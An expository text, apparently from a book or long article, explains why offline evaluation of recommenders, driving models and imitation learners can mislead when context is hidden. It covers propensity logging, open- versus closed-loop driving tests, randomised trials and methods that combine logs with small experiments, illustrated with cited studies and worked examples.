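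Merkov and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo describe a team whose recommendation program first uses one feature of each user, then two. The team decides that the second feature isn't worth the engineering effort and goes back to a one-feature model, trained on the previous day's log, in which the second feature still influenced the recommendations. The same training procedure worked before the program used that feature, but now the model's estimates are confounded and it picks the wrong items for some users. In a simulation, the click rate dropped for a day, then recovered because the next log came from the simpler program.

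In an A/B test, the error can last much longer. Suppose system A uses one feature, system B uses two, and the company retrains both every day on their combined log. B's choices then confound A's training for as long as the test runs. In the simulation, A's click rate stayed lower than when each system learned from its own log, so the live test would underestimate how well A would do alone. Keeping separate logs removes the bias but leaves each system with less training data.

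Splitting the work between teams can have the same effect. If one team predicts clicks and another predicts purchases after a click, and each uses different features, both models omit facts that influenced the recommendations. Merkov and colleagues suggest fitting one model with all the features, then using it to find the best rule that the simpler system can run. They show how these errors arise and simulate some of them, but they don't measure how often the errors occur or how much damage they do in real companies, so "pervasive" describes the practices better than the proven damage.

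*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that standard checks of the data don't detect this kind of bias. One check compares each action's frequency with its logged propensity. If the evaluator estimated the propensities from those frequencies, the two match automatically. Another check tests whether the weights average 1, as they should. In the airline's log, a system that emails everyone matches the logged action in half of the cases. Those cases get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, so the average is exactly 1, even though the estimate is 12 points too high.

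Jeunen and London also simulated a choice between two items. Every user has a 70% chance of liking the first item, while only fans of the second like it, and they always do. If half of the users are fans, recommending the second item to everyone would succeed 50% of the time. But if the old system showed users the item that suited them better in 90% of cases, the second item has a recorded success rate of 90%, and an evaluator who doesn't know who the fans are would choose it. The first item, which is the correct choice, has the higher recorded success rate only if the old system made the less suitable choice more than 30% of the time. Each estimate used two million simulated records, so chance can't explain the error.

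Jadidinejad and colleagues looked for such errors in real ratings. They scored recommenders by how near the top each ranked the items a user had rated highly. On a dataset of film ratings, one model scored 0.373 and another 0.369. Without four very popular films, which had received about 1% of the ratings, the first model scored 0.339 and the second 0.350. The researchers conclude that the second model is better and attribute the first result to the system that collected the ratings, which probably showed those films unusually often. But many people may just have wanted to watch those four, and the film data can't confirm either explanation because nobody collected ratings for randomly chosen films.

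A music dataset gives better evidence because some users also rated songs picked at random. In the usual test, one model narrowly beat another, 0.270 to 0.266, but on the random songs it narrowly lost, 0.169 to 0.172.

The researchers then compared 104 models on the music data and on a smaller coat-shopping dataset. They treated each model's rank on the randomly chosen items as its correct rank. If we ignore ties, we can calculate from their rank correlations how often each method ordered a pair of models correctly.

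| Evaluation method | Music | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 81% | 60% |
| Weighting by estimated propensities | 82% | 61% |
| Separate scores for popular and other items, then averaged | 86% | 64% |
| Popular items left out | 86% | 75% |

Weighting by estimated propensities gave no significant improvement. Jadidinejad and colleagues attribute this to noise from very uneven weights. Jeunen and London point to another likely cause. The propensities depended only on each item's popularity, as if the old system had shown everyone the same items. If it had personalised its recommendations, the weights ignored the information it used to do so. Leaving out the most popular items worked at least as well as weighting on both datasets, but it could mislead an evaluator whose users want popular items.

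### What to record at the time of the decision

The best remedy is to record the propensity at decision time instead of estimating it later. For each case, the log should contain the observed context x exactly as the program received it, the chosen action, the probability of that action and, later, the outcome. The probability has to reflect everything the program used to choose the action. If a program had chosen between emails and calls with the agents' probabilities, recording 0.8 or 0.2 in each case would be enough to recover the correct 50% and 60%, even if the airline deleted the type of problem for privacy reasons.

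Small logging mistakes can cause large errors. Agarwal and colleagues altered a day of MSN data to reproduce several mistakes they had encountered in practice. They trained a rule on the altered data and compared its estimated performance on that data with its performance on correct data. When the data was not altered, the two figures always agreed to within 5%.

| Mistake | How the researchers reproduced it | Factor by which the figures differed |
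|---|---|---|
| Features change after the decision | Replaced the browsing history in 20% of cases | 1.2 |
| Some outcomes arrive sooner than others | Moved clicks on two popular articles forward | 1.3 |
| A feature is missing when the system decides | Removed demographic data | 2.4 |
| The log contains an override with the original probability | Changed 10% of the actions | 3.0 |
| The chosen action becomes an input to the model | Added a field that marked it | 8.7 |

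Features often change because the log stores only a reference to a database entry, which another program later updates. Saving a copy of the values avoids this. Microsoft's service waits a fixed time after every decision, ten minutes for MSN, before adding the case to the training data, so that fast and slow outcomes are treated alike. It also records which version of the model made each decision and generates its random numbers in a repeatable way, so engineers can reproduce the decision later.

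Overrides matter most when people work alongside a program. Suppose the program picks an email with probability 0.5, but an agent reads the message and calls instead. Logging the call with probability 0.5 would be wrong, because that is the probability of the program's choice, not the agent's. The log should contain the program's recommendation, its probability, and what the agent did. The airline can then fairly compare all cases in which the program recommended an email with all those in which it recommended a call, whatever the agents did next. This comparison shows how well each recommendation works when agents are free to overrule it.

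None of this helps if the program always makes the same choice for the same input, because the other actions then have a propensity of zero. The airline could have its program call customers by default but choose at random between a call and an email in 10% of cases, so that 5% of customers get an email. Since the success rate of emails is 10 percentage points lower than that of calls, this would lower the overall success rate by half a point. After 10,000 cases, the log would contain about 500 emails, enough to estimate their success rate to within about 4 points.

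## Systems that act step by step

A car that steers slightly too far left changes everything its camera records from then on, whereas a chatbot's answer to one stored question doesn't change the next stored question. Evaluators can test driving software, robots and other systems that act repeatedly in two ways. In an open-loop test, the evaluator gives the system recorded situations and compares each of its actions with the recorded one. The system's actions don't affect the situations it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the system acts, usually in a simulator, and must then respond to the resulting situation.

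Open-loop tests take far less time. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) that a closed-loop test can take hours per model and that its results vary between runs. But an open-loop score can mislead for two separate reasons. The recorded driver may have acted on hidden context, and small errors may compound once the system's own actions determine what happens next.

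### Averaging a left turn and a right turn

Suppose a road ends at a T-junction, where half of the recorded drivers turned left (a steering value of −1) and half turned right (+1). The record omits their destinations. A system that always outputs the value a has a mean squared error of

½ (a + 1)² + ½ (a − 1)² = a² + 1.

Squared error is lowest at a = 0, which sends the car straight ahead and off the road. Always turning right has twice the squared error, although it would suit half the passengers and never cause a crash. Absolute error is the same for every value from −1 to +1, so it can't be used to tell a turn from a crash. If 60% of drivers had turned right, absolute error would be lowest for a full right turn, but squared error would be lowest at a = 0.2, which still sends the car off the road.

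Giving the system the route removes the problem. Among drivers with the instruction "turn right", every recorded value is +1, so turning right has the lowest error. In the 2017 study of route commands by Codevilla and colleagues, a simulated car driving in the town where it had trained reached its destination on 88% of trips with commands and 20% without them. An arrow pointing straight at the destination instead raised the rate only to 24%, because the network didn't learn to convert a direction into a series of turns.

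The version without commands rarely reached its destination, but it drove 5.8 km between infractions, compared with 2.3 km for the version with commands, because it could take the easier way at every junction. An evaluator who counted only infractions would have preferred the version without commands.

### How small errors compound

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, explain why a system can fail even when the record omits none of the context. A system that imitates human drivers learns how they respond to situations their own driving produced. If the drivers always stayed near the middle of the lane, the system has no examples of how to return from the edge.

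At 10 metres per second, a car that points 1° off course drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second and would leave a typical lane in about five seconds. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path for every measurement, so the error never exceeds 1°. A system that alternates between 1° left and 1° right would have the same squared error in this test but stay in its lane.

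One remedy is to include examples of recovery in the training data. In the 2017 study, the data included 12 minutes in which the researchers disturbed the steering and the driver corrected it. Without those minutes, the success rate fell from 88% to 56%, although the car still received its route commands. The study removed the route commands and the recovery examples separately, so their effects can be distinguished.

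### A comparison of 45 driving models

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models that differed in their training data, network and training method. Each model predicted the steering angle, and the researchers compared its errors on recorded driving with its success on 25 simulated trips in an unfamiliar town. For each offline score, the table gives the strength of its correlation with driving success among the half of the models that did best on that score.

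| Offline score | Correlation with driving success |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| The same, with disturbances added to the recorded steering | 0.54 |
| The same, with cameras facing forward, left and right | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of moments with the wrong direction (left, straight or right) | 0.65 |
| Share of moments with an error above a set fraction of the recorded angle | 0.64 |

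Leaving out the worse half of the candidates tends to lower a correlation, but the lower figure is still relevant because a buyer also chooses among the better ones. The side cameras probably helped because their images resemble what a car sees when it points the wrong way, so the test also covered recovery. Adding up errors over several moments should expose a steady drift, but surprisingly it didn't help.

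The researchers also simulated 12 practical choices, such as which network depth to use. Choosing by squared error gave the best driver in six of them, and choosing by the score based on a fraction of the recorded angle did so in ten. Random picks would have been right in nearly five, counting ties as the researchers did. Averages can hide the mistakes that matter most. Two models had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them.

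All 45 models received route commands, so a hidden destination can't explain the weak correlation. Some context was still hidden from the models, because the program that supplied the expert driving had access to the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian.

Newer open-loop scores match closed-loop rankings more closely. Wang and colleagues compared published results for systems tested both ways. Among seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths ordered 11 of the 21 pairs correctly, about as many as expected by chance. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether following a four-second plan would lead to a collision, leaving the road or too little progress. For eight systems, its score ordered 25 of 28 pairs correctly. One system, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving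 too slowly. Their comparison can't separate the effects of hidden context from those of compounding errors, because the two tests also differ in their scenes, traffic and penalties.

### Why leading models fail simple turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., November 2026) examined whether models that score well on NAVSIM can make an ordinary turn. The researchers collected 269 turns of about 90 degrees from three simulators (AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM) that reconstruct scenes from real drives. They tested six released models, four of which had current NAVSIM scores. A model failed a turn if it left the road, caused a collision, took the wrong exit, stalled or never reached the junction.

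| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On NAVSIM's own turns, these four models produced successful plans in 86 to 95% of cases, under a stricter rule than the closed-loop one. On AlpaSim, their ranking is the exact reverse of their NAVSIM ranking, although only garage's lead is clearly larger than sampling error. Rankings also differ between the simulators, with WA-JEPA and DrivoR doing best on HUGSIM and garage on AlpaSim, in each case the simulator on which the model's developers report results. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a simulator that none of the developers used.

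The open-loop test barely measures whether a model uses its route. About half of NAVSIM's turns begin with the car already turning, so the model only has to continue. A version of garage without route information lost less than half a point on NAVSIM, but passed 7, 19 and 29 percentage points fewer turns on AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. (The two versions also differ by one stage of training.)

Even a model that receives the route may not use it. When the researchers swapped the command "left" for "right" at T-junctions, the direction of WA-JEPA's plan changed by less than one degree. In its training data, 78% of the turns could be predicted from the car's earlier motion, so the model rarely needed the command. An evaluator can test any system the same way, by changing an input that should matter and checking whether the output changes.

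Other experiments in the study suggest that the cars failed to correct errors. In 88 turns that three models had passed, the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it towards each model's weaker side made 22 of the turns fail, while moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. In 71 failed turns, they rotated each plan by the car's heading error, typically one or two degrees. This correction rescued 36 turns, compared with three when its direction was random. The car had the same route information in both cases, so a missing destination can't explain the difference.

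The researchers then trained a lane-keeping model to turn. Its success rate on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after training on recorded drives. It reached 76% after the model drove in the simulator while a program labelled each situation it got into with a path back to the lane. Without those labelled situations, its success rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on the three simulators.

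Gao and colleagues cite two other closed-loop tests, which cover dangerous events rather than ordinary turns. In NeuroNCAP (2024), two well-known models collided with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in 89% and 93% of runs. In NavSafe-∞ (2026), which covers 28 kinds of event, the best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. Improvements in open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results.

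### Imitating an expert who sees more

Hidden context and compounding errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the car's camera can't see. In the recorded data, braking is then good evidence of danger ahead, so the best prediction is more braking. When the system drives, it may brake by mistake, treat its own braking as evidence of danger, and keep braking. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this latching in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* and cite cases with steering, braking and acceleration.

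They illustrate it with a machine that has five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner has records of the expert's pulls and of a signal after each pull that indicates, sometimes falsely, whether the lever was correct.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is right 70% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and the signal says it was wrong. The probability that the lever was correct after all is

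0.3 / (0.3 + 4 · 0.7) ≈ 10%.

A learner that treats its own pull as one of the expert's calculates instead

(0.9 · 0.3) / (0.9 · 0.3 + 4 · 0.025 · 0.7) ≈ 79%.

It will therefore probably pull the same lever again, adding more false evidence. If the signal were right 99% of the time, the second figure would be 8% and the learner would try another lever. Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp switches in their simulations. Where latching occurred, the learner was right in only about a fifth of episodes, even after 2,000 pulls.

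An open-loop test doesn't reveal this, because the earlier actions in the record are the expert's own. Wang and colleagues cite a related finding that a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset.

The remedy is to let the learner act in the environment during training. Either an expert labels what they would have done, or the training compares the learner's complete runs with the expert's. The learner's random pulls then no longer predict the expert's choice, so it learns to rely on the signals. Swamy and colleagues prove that such a learner can match the expert's average performance in the long run if its observations eventually reveal the hidden context and it can recover from early mistakes. If the signal is right only half the time, it carries no information and no method works. Similarly,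 a car can't learn through practice where its passenger wants to go if nothing it observes depends on the destination.

They tested this on simulated running robots. The expert had the target speed, but in one task the learner received only a signal of whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A learner that used only records performed worse when it was also given the last five moments of history, while one that practised with expert labels showed no sharp decline. In the standard versions of these tasks, nothing is hidden, and a learner can match the expert from records alone. The researchers could therefore attribute the new difficulty to missing context, because they had hidden the speed themselves.

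### When the expert served a different mix of people

Practice alone may not help if the experts' cases had a different mix of contexts from the learner's. As with the airline's old replies, records that omit the context can fit both the experts' rule and its opposite. A different mix can even make the opposite rule fit better. Suppose 70% of the patients in the records needed a cup on their right and 30% on their left, and the expert always chose correctly. The shares are reversed on a new ward. A care robot there can observe each patient's condition but has to learn the rule by reproducing the recorded 70–30 split. It can match that split perfectly by offering every patient the cup on the wrong side.

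A simulation of a recommender system by Tennenholtz and colleagues produced this kind of failure. When the mix of users matched the records, the imitator performed as well as possible. As the mix moved towards its mirror image, performance fell to a catastrophic level, although the imitator's own measure still indicated success. The imitator could practise with the new users but received no feedback on their satisfaction. The researchers deliberately made the changes in the mix severe, so the result shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

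Imitation is safer when the missing fact affects what happens next but not which results are good. In a simulated building, the records omitted the position of the walls. Changing the mix of wall layouts did no harm, because the system could observe the walls when it was in use and the goal did not depend on them. More generally, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the hidden context changes the reward for any step by at most ε in either direction, a system that reproduces the expert's overall pattern of situations and actions loses at most 2ε per step on average.

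When a system gets feedback on its results, an expert's records become useful again even if the mix of situations has changed. In this method, the system learns from its rewards and gives more weight to expert sessions that resemble the situations it now faces. In four simulated care tasks, including feeding and dressing, learning with the expert's records worked better than learning without them, and the reweighting often improved the results further.

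### What a simulator leaves out

A closed-loop simulator exposes compounding errors but, like a simulated user, it contains only the hidden context its builders thought to model. If drivers in a certain town usually let the first oncoming car turn left, and the simulated drivers never do, the simulator may give a higher score to a system that would cause confusion there. Running more simulated trips doesn't correct this, and a second simulator with the same omission would probably give similar results.

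The three simulators in the LaWanle study have limitations that can affect a ranking. On AlpaSim, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so they often hit a cautious car from behind. HUGSIM has no traffic-light signals, and in 81% of its scenarios it adds scripted vehicles, some of which steer into the tested car. Its overall score therefore mostly reflects how a system handles that traffic. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 overall, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%.

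The software that converts a plan into steering also affects the results. With a different controller on Odyssey, the researchers' own model passed only six of 12 turns it had passed before. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends combining at least one test based on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react. A developer with test cars on the road can also look at where safety drivers take over. If drivers repeatedly take over at a junction that the simulated car handles easily, the simulator is probably missing something important about that junction.

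## Using a small live trial to settle the comparison

Unlike simulated users, live users have all of their hidden context. Suppose the airline runs a randomised trial of systems A and C on customers who ask about cancellation. Randomisation gives both groups the same mix of hidden contexts on average, so if C succeeds more often than A by more than chance would explain, C is better on average for the customers in the trial.

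The trial balances the hidden context without revealing it. If 45% of the customers have flexible tickets, C should win by about 10 points, but the trial won't show that A was better for those 45% or that the result depends on ticket type.

### How many customers a trial needs

Suppose the airline accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the systems are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂. Each system then needs about

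n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

customers. With C at 55% and A at 45%, this is 7.84 · 0.495 / 0.01, or about 400 per system. For a difference of half a percentage point, it is about 160,000 per system.

Those numbers are for a statistically significant result. If the airline has to pick one of the two systems anyway, fewer customers may be enough. With 100 per system, C would come out ahead about 92% of the time.

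The airline should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one system. Otherwise, someone who gets a wrong "yes" from A may ask again and reach C, which mixes up the effects of the two systems.

### Cases where both systems act alike

If cancellation questions make up 10% of the total and the systems answer the rest identically, C's 10-point lead on cancellation questions shrinks to 1 point overall. Detecting that would take about 39,000 questions per system. If the airline counts only the cancellation questions, it needs about 400 per system, which will arrive among the first 4,000 questions each system receives. The other questions add noise but no information about the difference, as Jeunen points out in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026).

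Many recommenders choose partly at random, so two systems may take the same action with different probabilities. In that case, the evaluator can multiply each outcome by the weight

w = [P_A(a|x) − P_B(a|x)] / [t · P_A(a|x) + (1 − t) · P_B(a|x)].

P_A and P_B are the probabilities that systems A and B would take the recorded action a, and t is the share of cases assigned to A. The average of the weighted outcomes estimates A's lead over B. An outcome gets a weight of zero if both systems were equally likely to take the recorded action.

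Jeunen proves that, after subtracting a suitable constant from every outcome, this estimate is never noisier than the ordinary difference in averages. The most efficient trial doesn't always split users evenly. Konishi and colleagues arrived at the same weights for an even split. In their simulated trials on video-viewing data, the ordinary comparison needed 350 to 400 cases and the weighted comparison needed 100 to 200 to reduce the risk of choosing the wrong system to 5%.

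Both methods assume that an action has the same effect whichever system takes it. This assumption is wrong if one chatbot is slower than the other, or if customers have learned to distrust one of them.

### Combining a small trial with replayed outputs

Companies that offer several language models often have large logs of sessions in which users chose the model themselves. Suppose half of the readers of a news service are in a hurry and half want detail, and 80% of each group choose the model whose summaries suit them. The table gives invented numbers for the share of readers who are satisfied.

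| Summaries | Readers in a hurry | Readers who want detail | All readers | Readers who chose this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% |
| Detailed | 50% | 80% | 65% | 74% |

The log contains only the last column, where the concise model is ahead. Assigning the models at random would give 60% and 65%, but such experiments disrupt users, so they are usually small. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to learn more from a small experiment by combining it with replay, which means rerunning each model on stored inputs.

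Replay shows what each model would have written, and the randomised sample shows how people rate such text. For input x, the value of model k is

q(x, k) = Σ_m P(m|x, k) · s(x, m),

where P(m|x, k) is how often the model produces output m, and s(x, m) is the average rating of that output in the randomised sample. Averaging q over the inputs gives the model's overall value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this is correct under five assumptions.

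| Assumption | What could violate it |
|---|---|
| The trial assigns models at random | Users switch to another model when they dislike the assigned one |
| Replay produces outputs as often as real use does, and the trial includes ratings of such outputs | The developer has updated the model, or the stored input lacks a document that the model had read |
| Given the input, the output and the hidden context, ratings follow the same pattern in the log, the trial and later use | People rate more harshly when they know they are in a test |
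| Hidden context affects the output only through the recorded input and the choice of model | The user sends an unrecorded follow-up |
| The trial's inputs come from the population that the comparison is about | Only enthusiasts volunteer for the trial |

They also assume that the choice of model affects the rating only through the output, so a famous brand name or a slow reply must not change the rating.

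The proof combines the first and fourth assumptions. Random assignment makes the model independent of the user's hidden context, and under the fourth assumption the output gives no further information about that context. So among trial users with the same input, those who received a particular summary have the same mix of hidden contexts as everyone else, and their average rating is an unbiased estimate of how the whole group would rate that summary. The other assumptions let the evaluator apply that rating to replayed outputs and to future users.

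Averaging each model's trial ratings would also estimate its overall value without bias. But with 20 models and 200 yes/no ratings, each model has only about ten ratings, and its average could be off by 30 percentage points. Replay makes every rating useful for evaluating every model, because a program that learns from all 200 ratings can score the replayed outputs of all 20 models. However, a free-text summary almost never occurs twice, so the evaluator can't look up s(x, m) and has to rely on the program's predictions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that 200 ratings are enough to make those predictions accurate.

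The proof does not depend on the large log. The log's ratings may be biased by who chose which model, but they can still reduce the estimation error. For example, a program can learn roughly what people like from the log, then correct its estimates with the randomised ratings.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of doing this. Two of them used a single source, either the trial ratings or the log. In their summarisation test, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles, and a language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four simulated types of user gave these qualities different weights. The table shows the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, from using the system each method recommended for an article instead of the best one.

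| Cases in the log | Randomised ratings | Loss using only the randomised ratings | Loss with the best method that used the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log seems to help with 20 randomised ratings but not with 200. The evidence is fairly weak, because the noise is about as large as the benefit of the log. The method in the third column ignores the log, so its loss shouldn't depend on the log's size, and the difference between 0.0170 and 0.0140 must be mostly noise. Across all 48 settings, the best method on average pooled both sources and used the randomised ratings to set the log's weight. Using the log alone came second, so self-selection did little harm in this test.

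The coding test used proposed fixes for real software bugs. When the score depended only on a fix's size, location and focus, the best method learned a compact description of the fixes from the log and used the randomised ratings to score it. When the score depended mainly on whether the fix worked, this method did clearly worse than relying on the log's ratings, because the description contained little information about whether a fix worked. An evaluator who compresses outputs should therefore check that the compressed version still predicts success.

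In both tests, the researchers created the log and the trial by resampling the same stored outputs. The tests compare ways of using the data but don't show that the five assumptions hold in a real product. Jin and Syrgkanis still recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

### Why replay fails for conversations

The fourth assumption fails once a user can reply. Suppose the airline has a stored conversation in which A said "yes" and the customer answered "Great, thanks". The airline wants to replay it with system D, which would have asked for the ticket type. "Great, thanks" doesn't answer that question, and the real reply would have depended on the customer's ticket, which nobody recorded.

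The customer writes half of the conversation, so it depends on hidden context even when the first message and the model are fixed. Treating the whole conversation as one output doesn't remove that dependence. A simulated customer could supply the missing replies, but they would reflect the assumptions about the customer built into the simulator.

Random assignment still works if the evaluator assigns whole conversations and compares their final outcomes, as in the study where members of the public consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. Such a trial needs no replay, but the ratings of one model's conversations are of little use for evaluating another model.

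### Reusing an earlier trial for an updated model

Developers update models often, and a new trial for every version would be slow and expensive. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how to use an earlier trial to calculate the range in which a new model's results must lie. They consider trials that assign whole hospitals to different versions of a warning system, or to no system.

Suppose the trial tested a system that alerts doctors when a patient's risk score is above 70. The trial also provides data on every output of a new version with a threshold of 80, because patients above 80 received alerts in some hospitals and patients below 80 went without them in others. A version with a threshold of 60 would also alert doctors to patients between 60 and 70, which no hospital in the trial did. If these patients make up 10% of the total, this version's survival rate is uncertain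 by at least 10 percentage points, however large the trial was.

Doctors may also distrust a system that has raised many false alerts and ignore its correct ones. Chen and Oberst assume that the same alert leads to outcomes at least as good when it comes from a better-performing model. The outcomes after an alert in the old trial then give a lower limit on those expected from a better model and an upper limit on those expected from a worse one. Chen and Oberst also assume that when the system raises no alert, doctors act as they would without any system.

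The paper's simulation has four equal-sized groups of patients. The sickest group gains little from alerts, because doctors already pay attention to these patients. Alerts help the other three groups far more. The trial tested a model that alerts only for group 2, another that alerts for groups 3 and 4, and no alerts. The best of these had a survival rate of 57%. The table compares two untested models. Its ranges are calculated from the paper's assumed survival rates and ignore sampling error.

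| New model alerts for | Accuracy at predicting disease | True survival rate | Range implied by the old trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 82.5% |
| Groups 1 (sickest) and 2 | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 62.5% |

Choosing by accuracy would pick the worse model. The two models' ranges don't overlap, so the old trial is enough to identify the better one, although it included neither. The trial also shows that the better model is better than everything it did include. The worse model's range is wider, mainly because no hospital had received alerts about the sickest group.

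An evaluator can partly check these assumptions if the trial included at least two models. If the assumptions hold, patients for whom both models raised an alert should do no worse with the better-performing model, and patients for whom neither did should have the same outcomes with either model. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models that differ in whom they alert for. Including one that always raises an alert wouldn't help, because doctors would soon ignore it and evaluators would learn little from its results about a sensible system.

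An old A/B test can also help evaluate rules that treat some people differently from others. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) simulates a test in which a treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 80% in one group, makes no difference in a second and lowers it from 80% to 10% in a third. If the groups are equally large, treating everyone and treating nobody both succeed 47% of the time, so the A/B test finds no difference between them. The same data show that treating only the first group would succeed 70% of the time.

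This works only if the record shows which group each person belongs to. Alves and colleagues also try the chosen rules before launch in a simulator, which uses the same success rates that generated the old data. They describe this simulation as a best case that doesn't cover changes over time or in the population.

### Screening candidates before a live test

A live trial is easier to justify if checks that take little effort have already removed the candidates likely to fail. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks for the online marketplace Thumbtack. The programs studied are bandits, which learn by trying actions and favouring those that work. Here they choose a push notification for each user. The company wants purchases or bookings, but these happen weeks later, so the bandits learn from an earlier signal, such as same-day activity.

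The evaluator makes five checks in a fixed order. The first is whether messages that score well on the quick signal also lead to more purchases, and the second is whether choosing a message for each user is better than sending everyone the best single one. The evaluator then checks whether the signal occurs often enough to learn from, whether the confidence intervals are trustworthy, and how long a live test would take.

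The quick signal can fail the first check even when it is associated with purchases among individual users. At Thumbtack, people with more same-day activity were more likely to buy, but the messages that produced the most activity tended to produce the fewest purchases. The rank correlation across the five messages was −0.8. With only five messages, a correlation at least that negative would occur by chance about one time in 15, so the result justifies caution about the signal but doesn't prove that it is misleading. In a simulation with the same pattern, a program that followed the signal did 50% worse than choosing messages at random.

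Confidence intervals are misleading when few logged actions match those a new system would choose. One analysis used about 10,000 records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had shown some 80 items at random. A new system that picks one item for each user would match only about 125 of those records. At the site's click rate of roughly 0.4%, those matches would contain about half a click on average.

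The researchers used these records to estimate the click rate of another recommender, whose true rate was 0.420%. A method that filled the gaps with a prediction model gave an interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which doesn't include the true rate. Intervals based on propensity weighting did include it, but they were about 0.8 percentage points wide, nearly twice the click rate. An evaluator who preferred the narrower interval would have been confident in a wrong estimate. With so little overlap, evaluators can't use the log to tell two similar systems apart.

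A static estimate also does not measure how fast a program learns. In another simulation, two signals favoured the same messages, but one was available for every user and the other for only 10%. The programs were equally good when trained on the complete data, but when they learned step by step, the one with the frequent signal was 50 points ahead early on.

Lee and colleagues say that passing the checks only qualifies a candidate for a live test. Their own experience supports this, since overall business results didn't improve when Thumbtack later ran a live test with the signal that the checks had favoured. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the messages, which worked about equally well for the users who made most of the purchases.

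### Where offline and live results agreed

Offline estimates can be very accurate when the stored data come from random choices. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) tested this on Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. For ten days, Yahoo showed one group of visitors a randomly chosen article from a pool of about 20, producing about 40 million records. To evaluate a recommender, the researchers went through the records in order and kept those in which it would have shown the same article. About one record in 20 matched, leaving around 2 million.

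During the same ten days, another group of visitors received articles from a real recommender. The offline estimates of its click rate were very close to the live results, both for individual articles and for each day overall. Visitors in the live group often saw the same article several times, which made them less likely to click, so the researchers had to count repeated views as one.

The researchers then compared programs that kept learning while in use. Yahoo's editors sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the log didn't include these interventions, so offline and live click rates differed. For each program and day, the researchers divided the offline rate by the live one. If the interventions affected all programs equally, a plot of one program's daily ratios against another's should follow a line with a slope of 1.

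The slope was 1.019 when Li and colleagues compared two simple programs over 16 days, and 1.113 when they compared one of these with a personalised program over 18 days. They conclude that the offline comparison was reliable despite the interventions. That seems right for large differences, but a slope of 1.113 could mean that the offline test was biased toward one program by about 11%, enough to reverse a smaller live difference.

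The method worked because Yahoo chose the articles at random and collected the offline and live data on the same days from similar visitors, so hidden context had the same distribution in both.

A live trial can also show which offline scores are worth using later. Wilm and Normann describe such a trial, run at the online shop OTTO in 2024, in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025). They trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. Each of five random groups of users then received recommendations at a different setting, for a total of 26.5 million impressions in two weeks.

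One offline score, recall, was the share of cases in which the item a user clicked next was among the top 20 recommendations. When recall rose by 1%, the live click rate rose by about 0.9%, but the share of clicks that led to a purchase fell by 0.2%. A second score was the share of clicked items in the top 20 that were also ordered. It predicted live purchases per click, though less precisely. The product of the two scores predicted the number of items sold.

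A shop that looked only at recall would have predicted clicks correctly but been wrong about purchases per click. The scores came from only five versions of one model, so these links are less certain than the millions of impressions make them look. A recommender with a different design might have higher recall without selling more. Wilm and Normann's results are most useful to OTTO when it adjusts the same model.

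### When a trial is too dangerous, too slow or out of date

Every live trial gives some people the worse system. In a shop, that may mean a few lost sales, but in a hospital, patients could die. A small trial can also easily miss rare harms. If none of 400 customers is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. Detecting an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 people per system, and some of them would be harmed during the trial.

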